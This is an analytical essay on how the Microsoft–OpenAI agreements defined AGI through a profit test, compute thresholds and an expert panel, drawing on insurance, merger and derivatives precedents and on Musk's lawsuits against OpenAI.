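Profit was a measurable proxy for what the drafters cared about. Proxies carry what insurers call basis risk, the chance that the proxy is met when the real event has not happened, or is not met when it has. Some invented companies show how large that risk was here. Each spends $8 billion a year on research and training, regardless of sales. Its annual profit is the number of customers times the difference between the price and the cost of serving one customer, minus the $8 billion. It passes the test if it could make $100 billion in ten years.

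| System | Customers | Price per year | Cost per customer | Profit over ten years | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model in a price war | 200 million | $200 | $150 | $20 billion | No |
| The same model with no rivals | 200 million | $600 | $150 | $820 billion | Yes |
| Mediocre assistant sold with dominant office software | 400 million | $70 | $20 | $120 billion | Yes |

Suppose the strong model outperforms professionals at most paid work. If several other companies have models just as good, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The profit test is then not met, even though AGI has arrived. The basis risk is probably greatest when several developers reach the same ability at about the same time, which is the situation that worries people who want a superintelligence line.

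The mediocre assistant drafts emails and summarises meetings, but does most other work worse than people. Its owner includes it in an office package that 400 million workers already depend on, and raises the price by $70 a year. Customers pay because switching software would cost them more. The profit test is met although nothing like AGI exists, because the profit comes from the seller's market power.

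A third company builds a very strong system and never sells it. The system does the work of 10,000 researchers who would each have cost $500,000 a year, which saves $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years. Judged on those savings, the system fails the $100 billion test even if it is the most capable in the world. The board could instead estimate what the system would earn if the company sold it, but with no customers and no price, the estimate would be close to a guess. This case matters in practice because the October 2025 agreement has a category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only", which it counts among OpenAI's confidential research methods.

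A forecast can also cross the threshold while the system stays the same. A company that expects 150 million customers, a price of $240 a year, a cost of $120 per customer and the same $8 billion of fixed spending would make $10 billion a year, or exactly $100 billion over ten years.

| Change to the forecast | Profit per year | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Price 10% lower | $6.4 billion | $64 billion |
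| Cost per customer 25% lower | $14.5 billion | $145 billion |
| Research and training cost $12 billion a year | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| Sales last 15 years instead of ten | $10 billion | $150 billion |

All of these assumptions would be reasonable for a product whose market is only a few years old. The basis risk runs in both directions, and the result depends heavily on who picks the assumptions. A board that wanted to end Microsoft's rights could choose the lower estimate of running costs, and Microsoft could object that rivals would force the price down. Microsoft could press that objection through its right to approve the method.

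The profit test could still have suited the two companies. If their main concern was that investors recover the agreed return before OpenAI took back its technology, profit was a close measure of what they cared about, and the basis risk was small. The risk would be much larger for a legislature that used the test to draw a line at superintelligence.

### Catastrophe bonds and drug milestones

Insurers have had a similar problem for decades. An insurer that sells a catastrophe bond takes investors' money and pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims, and otherwise the investors get it back. The simplest way to define the disaster is by the insurer's own losses. This covers the insurer for exactly what it has lost, but adding up the claims may take years, and investors can dispute which ones count. The Daily Star recalls a five-year dispute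 of this kind over the 2008 hurricane.

A trigger such as wind speed or air pressure removes most of that argument but adds basis risk. Jamaica had a $150 million bond, arranged by the World Bank, whose payout depended on the air pressure at the centre of a storm. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage to the island in July 2024, but the pressure had not fallen far enough and the bond paid nothing. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the same bond paid in full. Many insurers still choose bonds that pay according to their own losses, because they would rather risk a dispute than a storm that ruins them without triggering the payment.

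The charter's definition resembles a bond that pays on actual losses, because it describes the event the parties care about and leaves them to argue over whether it has happened. The profit test uses a number, as a wind gauge does, but a gauge records a storm that has already passed. The ability to earn $100 billion is closer to a forecast, and the parties would have disagreed about that too. The profit test therefore added basis risk without removing the dispute. A test of profit already earned would have avoided most of the argument, but it would have come too late to be much use to OpenAI.

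Milestone payments in drug mergers, such as those due on regulatory approval, come closer to a trigger both sides can observe. They let a buyer and a seller who disagree about a drug's prospects agree on a price.

Buyers and sellers still end up in court. In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought a smaller firm, Syntimmune, for $400 million plus up to $800 million in milestone payments. The sellers sued in Delaware. In *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals* (2024), the court found that the drug had reached its first milestone, the successful completion of an early clinical trial, and that Alexion owed $130 million. The court also found that Alexion had broken a promise to make commercially reasonable efforts towards the later milestones when it abandoned the drug.

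The word "successful" made a milestone that otherwise looked factual depend on judgement, much as "ability" did in the profit test. The buyer also controlled whether the later milestones could happen at all, which is why the sellers had insisted that it promise to make an effort to reach them. OpenAI had similar control over its own profits, since it chose what to release, when, and at what price. A developer that wanted to stay below a profit threshold could keep its best system for internal use.

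### The compute threshold in the 2025 agreement

The October 2025 agreement introduced a second proxy, compute, for a different purpose. The earlier terms had barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI before 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. This private ban on building AGI was perhaps the closest the contracts came to a superintelligence line. The new agreement lifted it, so Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI is declared, its models are "subject to compute thresholds".

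Compute here means the computing power used to train a model, which engineers usually measure as the total number of arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate that total before training starts. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects them to average 40% of that speed over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some laws and regulations set thresholds based on this total.

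The companies have not published the figure. The announcement describes the thresholds as much larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today", which could mean the size of the computer rather than the number of operations. These are different measures, since 50,000 chips running for 200 days do the same amount of arithmetic as 100,000 chips running for 100 days. The announcement also gives no consequence for exceeding a threshold, though the natural reading is that each threshold is a ceiling. If the companies fixed the figure in October 2025, the ceiling will become more restrictive as the training runs of leading models grow.

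The compute thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI, but revenue sharing would end only after the panel verified the declaration. Taken literally, the announcement implies that a declaration would have freed Microsoft from the thresholds even if the panel later rejected it.

Compute has basis risk too. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 3 × 10²⁶ next year. A ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ would stop Microsoft from building it this year but not next year. A company can also use an enormous amount of compute on a model that performs badly or does only one narrow task, such as predicting the weather.

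| | Profit | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Demand, prices, rivals and costs, and only through them ability | The resources spent on a model, and only through them ability |
| When it can be known | Earned profit, years after release; a forecast, at any time but never for certain | Before training, as an estimate; afterwards, from the developer's records |
| When it fires wrongly | A weak product has market power | A very large training run produces a poor or narrow model |
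| When it fails to fire | Rivals push prices down, or the developer keeps the system to itself | The developer finds a cheaper way to train, or improves the model after training |

The difference in timing probably explains why the companies used the two proxies for different purposes. Sufficient AGI ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, and if the finding came a year late, Microsoft would have kept those rights a year too long, which money could largely make up for. The compute threshold limited what Microsoft could build, so it had to apply before the model existed. If the private ban on AGI had depended on profit, Microsoft could have built the system and started selling it before anybody could show a breach.

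## Choosing who decides: the board, the other party or an expert panel

Someone had to apply the charter's definition and the profit test, and two careful people could disagree about the result of either. Until October 2025 the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. Microsoft gained a limited say over the profit test in 2023, and the companies agreed on an outside panel in 2025. OpenAI gradually lost the final decision but always kept the power to start the process.

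### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's web page about its structure said, "The board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) also describes the authority as the board's alone. WIRED reported in 2025 that if Microsoft disagreed, its only remedy was to sue. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's veto over major decisions covered changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. That list does not include a finding of AGI, so Microsoft apparently could not veto a decision that would end its own licence.

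Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, told Fanatical Futurist (2023) that letting one party's board decide when the other party loses its rights would be "unusual" in many circumstances. She pointed to two safeguards: the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission of safe and beneficial AGI, not to investors, and most of its members held no equity in OpenAI.

Those safeguards protected the public more than they protected Microsoft, which needed the decision-maker to be independent of OpenAI and not just of its investors. Directors without shares had no personal reason to declare AGI early, but any who took the mission seriously might well have wanted to free the technology from a commercial licence as soon as they could defend doing so, which would also have helped OpenAI's finances.

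The board may also have known too little to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Two of its members in 2022, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media, according to testimony that GeekWire read. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. Even so, directors who could miss a product launch would have depended on managers to tell them that an unreleased model had reached AGI.

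Microsoft had more influence over the board than its lack of a seat suggests. On 17 November 2023 the directors fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, whose executives heard minutes before he did. Four days later Altman was negotiating his return and sending Nadella the names of possible directors. Nadella turned one down, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "Strong strong no" to a name. GeekWire compares this to a shadow veto, which seems a little strong, because Larry Summers joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had called him "too risky". Still, the directors who could from then on have ended Microsoft's licence took their seats after its executives had commented on the candidates.

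### Microsoft's right to contest

Under the profit test, OpenAI's board still made the finding, but WIRED reported that the finding needed Microsoft's acceptance and that Microsoft could not dispute it unreasonably. If the companies agreed on a forecasting method in advance and Microsoft could reject a result that departed from it, that requirement would fit with Microsoft's right to approve the method.

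Wording of this kind is common in commercial contracts. It usually means that a party needs a reason connected to the purpose of the clause, and a judge will ask whether the party could reasonably rely on that reason, not whether it was right. English courts, for example, do not let a landlord refuse consent to a new tenant to gain something the lease never promised.

The invented product would miss the $100 billion if its price fell by a tenth. Microsoft could surely object, reasonably, that rivals would force such a cut, but it would be unreasonable for it to refuse because losing its exclusive rights would hurt its cloud business.

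But OpenAI could also defend the higher price. A duty to be reasonable does not settle a dispute when both sides are reasonable, and Microsoft would keep its rights while the dispute continued. The right to contest therefore gave Microsoft a way to delay, though not a permanent veto.

If the two tests had separate consequences, as seems most likely, the stricter procedure applied to the wrong finding. OpenAI's board could decide by itself that AGI under the charter's words had been reached, which was the finding with the larger effect. It needed Microsoft's acceptance only for sufficient AGI, which ended exclusivity. The most likely explanation is that the companies agreed on the board's power in 2019, when Microsoft's executives thought AGI was remote, and negotiated the profit test after ChatGPT had made them more careful.

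### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI, whose board had the power to declare AGI, would do so prematurely by pointing to one high-performing model (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft had leverage that year because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure and, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, could lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not restructure by the end of December. Fortune counted the expert panel as a win for Microsoft.

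OpenAI and Microsoft published very little about the panel beyond its power to verify a declaration of AGI and the terms that would end once it verified one. The version of the announcement that Microsoft filed with the US securities regulator, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, repeats the same terms. Their joint statement of February 2026 added no detail.

The most informative later source is a podcast interview that Altman and Nadella gave the investor Brad Gerstner a few days after the announcement. Sharma's *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues* reproduces it. Gerstner said he understood that the two companies would jointly choose a kind of jury, which would rule fairly quickly. Neither chief executive corrected him. Altman said a formal process was necessary because the technology would take unexpected turns, and Nadella agreed that this was one reason they had set it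 up. This is decent evidence that the companies appoint the panel jointly, but it is an interviewer's summary of a contract that neither man wanted to discuss in detail.

| Question | What the companies have published |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the panel? | No names, number of members or qualifications |
| Who appoints them? | Nothing. Gerstner said that both companies would. |
| Which criteria do they apply? | Only that the definition had not changed by February 2026 |
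| Do they get access to the model? | Nothing |
| How sure must they be? | Nothing |
| How long do they have? | Nothing. Gerstner expected a fairly quick ruling. |
| Must they give reasons? | Nothing |
| Can either company appeal? | Nothing |

TechRadar immediately asked who would sit on the panel and how it would decide, and Ars Technica made a similar point in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* went further, arguing that the companies had turned a scientific milestone into a label they could apply or withdraw as it suited them. Part of that criticism goes too far. The companies wanted opposite findings, so a panel they had both accepted could well have been fair to both, and their lawyers probably answered most of the journalists' questions in the agreement. But nobody outside the two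 companies can check those answers, which limits what other drafters can learn from the panel.

The spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit did not fill the gaps. The Information reported on the day of closing arguments that AGI had been "ever-present" in the trial without anyone discussing it directly, and that the judge had told jurors the case was not a technical one.

OpenAI has been much more open about its safety panel. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person group, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a new system it finds unsafe. This panel works before a release, whereas the AGI panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI.

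| Process | Who could start it | Who could block it | Who could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board finding under the charter's words, from 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nobody outside the board. Microsoft could sue. | OpenAI's board, by not voting |
| Profit finding, from 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, on reasonable grounds | Microsoft, by contesting the method or result |
| Panel verification, from October 2025 | OpenAI, by declaring AGI | The panel | Possibly either company, if both had to agree on the members |

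Under the public terms, only OpenAI itself could start any of these processes. If it had built AGI and kept quiet, Microsoft, a regulator or a worried employee could not have called the panel. This makes some sense in a contract about money, because OpenAI gained from a finding of AGI and could be expected to ask for one. A developer facing a prohibition, however, would gain from staying silent. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, can alert regulators on its own initiative.

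### One declaration, step by step

Suppose OpenAI told Microsoft in writing on 2 March 2026, while the October 2025 terms were in force, that an internal research model was AGI.

The old rule left the decision to the board, but the October announcement refers only to a declaration "by OpenAI". After the restructuring, that could mean the directors of the nonprofit foundation, the directors of the company or Altman. The announcement also does not define a declaration, which matters because OpenAI's people use the term AGI freely. In 2026 the Australian Computer Society covered OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" and quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Neither that talk nor Altman's remark that "we built AGI" was a declaration under the contract, but the reason is not clear from the published terms.

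OpenAI's letter declaring AGI would immediately free Microsoft from the compute thresholds, so Microsoft could start a larger training run before the panel reached a decision. Nobody has published what would happen to that run if the panel then decided that OpenAI was wrong.

The companies would then need a panel. A panel chosen in advance could begin work that week, but if the companies still had to choose the members, Microsoft could turn down every name that OpenAI proposed. Contracts normally deal with this by letting a court or a professional body appoint someone after a set number of days, but the public terms include no such fallback.

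Delay would favour Microsoft, because OpenAI had to keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Gerstner used the example of a 15% share of $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would pay $3 billion a year, or $250 million for every month the panel took. It is unknown whether OpenAI could recover those payments if the panel eventually agreed that it had reached AGI.

Once appointed, the panel's members would need to know which definition of AGI was in force, and the companies have not confirmed this. They would also need evidence about the model. Since it is an internal research model, they would have only OpenAI's own records unless OpenAI let them run the model on its computers. If OpenAI had trained a better model by May, the panel would also need to know whether to judge the one OpenAI declared to be AGI in March or the best one available on the day of the decision.

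Suppose three members vote yes and two vote no. The terms do not specify whether that is enough. If it is not, OpenAI might declare AGI again in June with the newer model, since nothing published limits how often it could try. If it is enough, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods end. But Microsoft's engineers would already have learned some of those methods, and the companies have not explained what the engineers would have to stop doing.

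The dispute could also have lost its purpose before the panel reached a decision. The amendment of 27 April fixed the revenue share through 2030, which would have removed the most valuable question from any panel still at work that day.

### Expert determination

Parties to contracts have long sent technical disputes to specialists. In expert determination, a named specialist answers a defined question, such as what a building is worth or how much profit a business made, and the parties agree in advance to accept the answer. Arbitration is broader, because an arbitrator is a private judge who usually hears both sides and can decide legal claims and award damages. Statutes support arbitration and give courts only narrow grounds for setting an award aside, while expert determination depends almost entirely on the contract. An expert can generally investigate without holding a hearing, and if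 the loser doesn't comply with the result, the winner has to sue for breach of contract. In England, the loser can sue an expert for negligence, but arbitrators are immune from such claims.

The leading English case is *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992). Sherwood bought the shares in a company at a price that depended partly on its sales. The two sides' accountants disagreed about whether certain transactions counted as sales. Under the agreement, an independent firm of accountants, Coopers & Lybrand, settled the matter as an expert and not as an arbitrator, and its answer was final and binding. It sided with the buyer's accountants, and the sellers asked the court to reconsider the question.

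The Court of Appeal refused. It asked what the parties had agreed to send to the expert and whether the expert had done that job. A valuation of the wrong number of shares, or of shares in the wrong company, does not bind the parties, because they did not ask for it. They are bound by a mistake the expert makes while doing the agreed job. The accountants had done what the contract asked, so the court had no reason to check their view of what counted as a sale.

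This would give a panel deciding on AGI a great deal of power. Suppose the contract asked it whether a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If the panel measured "most" in hours and Microsoft thought the word meant wages, Microsoft would probably lose, because the panel would have answered the right question, even if wrongly. Microsoft could succeed if the panel had tested the wrong model or applied the profit test instead of the charter's definition. Later English judges have been less sure that an expert should have the last word on law. In *Barclays Bank v Nylon Capital* (2011), Lord Neuberger doubted that parties would normally intend to be bound by an expert's misreading of their contract.

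Delaware law, under which OpenAI's operating company is incorporated, gives experts a narrower role by default. In *Penton Business Media Holdings v Informa* (2018), the Court of Chancery considered a merger agreement that sent tax disputes to an accounting firm acting "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". The judge read this to mean that an expert ordinarily decides a factual question within its own field, while legal questions stay with the court unless the contract gives them to the expert. On that approach, a panel of computer scientists could find that a system beats professionals at work worth 42.5% of wages, and a judge would decide whether that share is "most economically valuable work".

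Large sums can depend on this boundary. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v Westinghouse* (2017), the buyer of a nuclear construction business claimed more than $2 billion through a clause that let an independent auditor adjust the price for working capital. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the clause covered only changes up to closing and did not let the buyer reopen the accounting behind the whole deal. A party that expects to do well in front of the expert will try to describe its dispute as technical, so drafters have to state which questions the expert can decide.

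Delaware's courts have also accepted an arrangement like OpenAI's original one. The stock option agreement in *Terrell v Kiromic Biopharma* (2023) sent disputes about its meaning to a committee of the company's own board. The Delaware Supreme Court treated this as expert determination and enforced it. That suggests a court would have recognised the 2019 arrangement, at least if the board acted in good faith. But nobody outside the companies knows which state's law governs the October 2025 agreement, or whether the panel members would have acted as experts or as arbitrators.

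### The committees that rule on defaults

A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Traders used to settle among themselves whether a default had happened, so two pairs could reach different answers about the same borrower. In 2009 the derivatives industry's association, ISDA, set up regional Determinations Committees that give one binding answer for the whole market.

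A full committee has 15 voting members: ten dealer banks and five investment firms. Firms that trade the swaps can put a question to it. A ruling that a default has occurred needs 80% of the votes, or 12, so the ten banks can't decide alone and any four members can stop a ruling. If neither answer gets 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who choose between the competing positions. Their power depends on how divided the committee was.

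| Committee vote | Share for the leading answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 3 | 80% | The committee's answer binds the market |
| 10 to 5 | 67% | Outside reviewers decide, and need all three votes to reject the leading answer |
| 8 to 7 | 53% | Outside reviewers decide, and need two of three votes to reject it |

The system's main attraction is that it always produces an answer, even when the committee is split. This avoids a stalemate, which would favour whichever party wants nothing to happen.

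The committees' most criticised decision concerned Greece. In February 2012 the Greek government agreed a deal for private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less than half as much. Parliament also passed a law letting a large majority of bondholders force the deal on the rest. On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no default had happened yet. Investors who had bought protection were about to lose most of their money, and many commentators concluded that the swaps were worthless as insurance. Others objected that the banks on the committee held positions in the contracts they were ruling on.

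ISDA and its defenders replied that the contract covered a restructuring that bound every holder, and that on 1 March Greece had not yet forced anyone to accept one. Greece used its new law to do so on 9 March. The committee ruled that day, again unanimously, that a default had occurred, and the sellers of protection paid 78.5 cents on the dollar. The investment firms on the committee had voted the same way as the banks both times, so it is hard to explain the first ruling by the banks' own positions.

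That is a good defence of the Greek ruling, but the conflict of interest remains because member firms still trade the contracts they rule on. The committees publish how each firm voted, which gives outsiders some check. Seats have also become harder to fill, because the work brings little reward and attracts criticism. A 2024 review by the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members.

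An AGI panel would have a harder job than the Greek committee. The committee could read the Greek law and the terms of the exchange, and the disagreement was mainly about timing. An AGI panel would depend on confidential evidence about a disputed concept. It would also probably sit only once, whereas the committees have ruled on many borrowers and built up habits that traders can predict.

### Designing a panel

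The choice of panel members matters most when the question is vague. Each company could appoint one expert and let the two choose a chair. This gives both sides some confidence that the panel understood their case, but the two appointees tend to act as advocates, leaving the chair to decide. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) reports an experiment in which professional arbitrators tended to favour the side that had appointed them, and hiding who had made the appointment reduced the effect. Joint appointment avoids this problem but gives each company a veto over names. It works best years before any dispute, when neither side knows which experts will help its case.

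If panel members are appointed early, one may join an AI company or buy shares in one before the panel meets. Conflicts of interest are already a serious problem, because most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for, advised or competed with a developer. Drafters could name a larger pool, with members drawn from it when a declaration is made, and give a neutral institution the power to fill vacancies. English property contracts often give that power to the president of the surveyors' professional body. AI has no equally obvious institution, so the drafters would need to find one willing to take on the role.

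Paying the panel is simpler. The two companies can split a fixed fee that does not depend on the result, and pay it into an account at the start so that neither can withhold it later. Unpaid membership has not worked very well for the Determinations Committees. A panel that relied on one side for repeat business would have a reason to favor that side, though repeat business is less likely here because AGI would arrive only once.

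The drafters also have to decide how much of the definition to leave to the panel. A narrow question, such as whether a system wins more than half of its comparisons on a named test, is quick to answer and leaves little room for argument, but the answer is only as good as the test. With a pass mark of half on GDPval, the panel would have had to answer yes too early. A broad question lets the panel weigh everything, but the panel then effectively writes the definition after the companies have signed the agreement. One compromise is to make the panel publish its reading of the definition before it sees any evidence about the system. Either company could then ask a court to review that reading before it seemed to favour either side.

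The panel's access to the model should probably not depend on either company's goodwill. If the panel relies on results that OpenAI supplies, OpenAI can choose tasks the model does well on or train it on similar ones. If the panel writes its own tests, it needs tasks the developer has not seen, people to do the same tasks for comparison, and enough computing power. For a test the size of GDPval, experts would need about 9,200 hours to do the tasks, before any grading.

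Even a test that large leaves room for doubt, so the standard of proof matters. Suppose a contract requires a system to win more than half of all such work, and the system wins 52% of 1,320 comparisons. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,320, or about 1.4 percentage points. The score is 1.45 standard errors above half, which corresponds to roughly 93% confidence that the true rate is over 50%. A panel that only had to find AGI more likely than not would verify the declaration, while one that needed 95% confidence would reject it.

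The voting rule has a similar effect. Suppose a panel has five members, each of whom independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time.

| Votes needed to verify | Chance of verifying when the system is not AGI | Chance of rejecting when it is AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |

Requiring a fourth vote nearly eliminates false verification, but the panel would then miss a real AGI about a quarter of the time. Microsoft would prefer the stricter rule and OpenAI the looser one. These figures are also optimistic because they assume the experts err independently, and five experts who look at the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes. An outside reviewer like those the Determinations Committees use would help with split votes, but only if the reviewer could assess the evidence from scratch.

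Whether to let a court review the result depends on which mistakes the parties fear more. A final decision is quick, keeps research secrets out of public hearings and stops the loser from delaying. But if the panel misreads the definition, a final decision could move billions of dollars with no way to correct the error. The English and Delaware cases suggest a workable division, in which the panel's findings about what the system can do are final and a court can decide what the contract means. The panel would have to explain its findings separately from its reading of the contract. If it answered only yes or no, a judge could not tell whether it had misjudged the system or misread the word "most".

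## Asking a court whether AGI has been reached

OpenAI's board never made a finding of AGI, so no judge had to review one. In February 2024 Elon Musk asked a court to make the finding itself. He was not a party to the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, but he had given OpenAI more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that, in return, Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit that would develop AGI for everyone's benefit and share its work openly, a promise he called the Founding Agreement.

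### The 2024 complaint

In the *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside Microsoft's licence. They asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secret OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, or on other large models OpenAI was still developing. They also asked for injunctions to enforce both rulings.

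OpenAI had said on its website that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. But OpenAI had also said there that its board would decide whether AGI had been reached, so Musk had to explain why a court should step in. His lawyers alleged that Altman and Microsoft had handpicked most of the board in November 2023 and that the new directors knew little about AI. They also alleged that the directors had every reason to delay a finding that would end Microsoft's licence, so that AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, would always be a day away.

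The evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was thin. The lawyers cited its scores on three exams. It placed in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and scored 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. They also quoted a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. For Q*, they had only the press report that some OpenAI employees had written a letter warning about its power, and they conceded that it was unclear what Q* was.

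None of this fits the contract's definition very well. The lawyers concluded that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires a system to outperform humans at most such work, and a wide variety of tasks can still be a small part of the economy. Passing an exam is not paid work, and it shows little about autonomy. GPT-4 came much closer to the lawyers' looser description, earlier in the same document, of a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". The Microsoft paper could have helped either side, depending on whether a judge gave more weight to "version" or to "incomplete".

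OpenAI's experts could also have challenged the exam scores. Eric Martínez showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking came from a comparison with a group that included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Compared with people who had passed, he estimated that GPT-4 ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

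A week after Musk sued, OpenAI filed its *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request for a judge who specialises in complicated cases. In a four-word aside, the company's lawyers wrote that the technology was not AGI. They spent far more space denying that any agreement with Musk existed. They also warned that the case would need expert witnesses, and that Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, would use the lawsuit to gain access to OpenAI's records and technology.

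OpenAI made its main objection to a ruling on AGI on 27 March, in a motion to strike that request from the case. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported both sides' arguments. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "Musk does not even know what Q* is" and that courts decide actual disputes, not hypothetical ones about unfinished technology. Musk's lawyers answered that OpenAI could always describe a system as in development, so no court could ever review it.

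OpenAI's objection was strong for Q*, because a judge could not have tested a system that Musk was unable to describe. It was weak for GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year and which any expert could have used. Musk still identified a real gap in his reply. If Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's research before release, a rule that courts may only consider released products would stop them from considering the most important systems.

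The court never ruled on any of this because Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's motions. His lawyers filed a standard four-page form, Local News Matters reported, and kept the right to sue again. Musk gave no reason, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. The most likely reason is that his contract claim was weak. The AGI request depended on the Founding Agreement, and his lawyers' only evidence that the agreement existed was OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and some emails.

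### The federal case and the 2026 trial

Musk sued again in federal court that August. His lawyers again alleged that OpenAI had reached the threshold of AGI, but they also wrote that Microsoft was close to developing a "complete" AGI system, which suggests that GPT-4 was not one.

The case then moved away from AGI. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists 21 claims, including fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering, and adds Microsoft as a defendant. The first claim is breach of an express contract, but the lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed it with no chance to amend. They had left it in only because removing it would have meant rewriting much of the rest.

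By the time of the trial, Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by taking donations for a charitable purpose and using them for something else. State attorneys general usually enforce such trusts, and California's had refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, as OpenAI told the judge in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). That October, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no legal right, or standing, to bring the claim and that there was no trust to enforce. The judge sent the case to trial anyway in January 2026 (Burnson, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

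The court could decide this case without determining whether OpenAI had built AGI. Musk's claim depended on what Altman and Brockman had promised about his money and whether they had kept that promise. AGI mattered only because the nonprofit's mission was to ensure that it benefited everyone. The remedies Musk wanted no longer depended on AGI either. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026), he asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

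Jury selection in Oakland began on 27 April 2026, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on technological progress. Alex Heath noted the coincidence in *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, an issue of Sources, his newsletter on the AI industry. He had thought the 2025 expert panel looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit", and he concluded that declaring AGI now meant nothing.

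The Information reported that the judge also barred both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI, partly to spare the jury. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the court. The 2019 contract was an exhibit, but the trial coverage does not describe any witness being asked whether an OpenAI model met the definition, and the jury did not have to answer that question.

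The jury reached its verdict on 18 May after about two hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The late filing defeated the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Field (2026) explained in The Verge that the third claim, against Microsoft, failed because it depended on the first.

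The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once. She said that she had always intended to accept it and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that nobody doubted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and that the only question was "WHEN they did it" (The Decoder, 2026).

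An appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known about the alleged wrong is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal would be against the judge's own findings. Even if Musk won the appeal, the case would return to the charitable trust question, not to whether GPT-4 was AGI.

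### What a court would have had to settle

If the 2024 suit had gone ahead, Musk would first have needed a right to enforce the limits of a licence between two other companies. California sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court required an outsider to show that benefiting people like them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue would fit its aims. Musk could have argued that the clause existed to keep AGI available to the public. But it is hard to believe that Microsoft would have signed a contract that let any donor or member of the public sue to end its licence. His lawyers tried to avoid this problem by suing on the Founding Agreement, to which Musk claimed to be a party.

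Microsoft was not a defendant in the 2024 case, and a judgment normally binds only the parties. If the court had declared that GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft could therefore have argued the question again in a case of its own.

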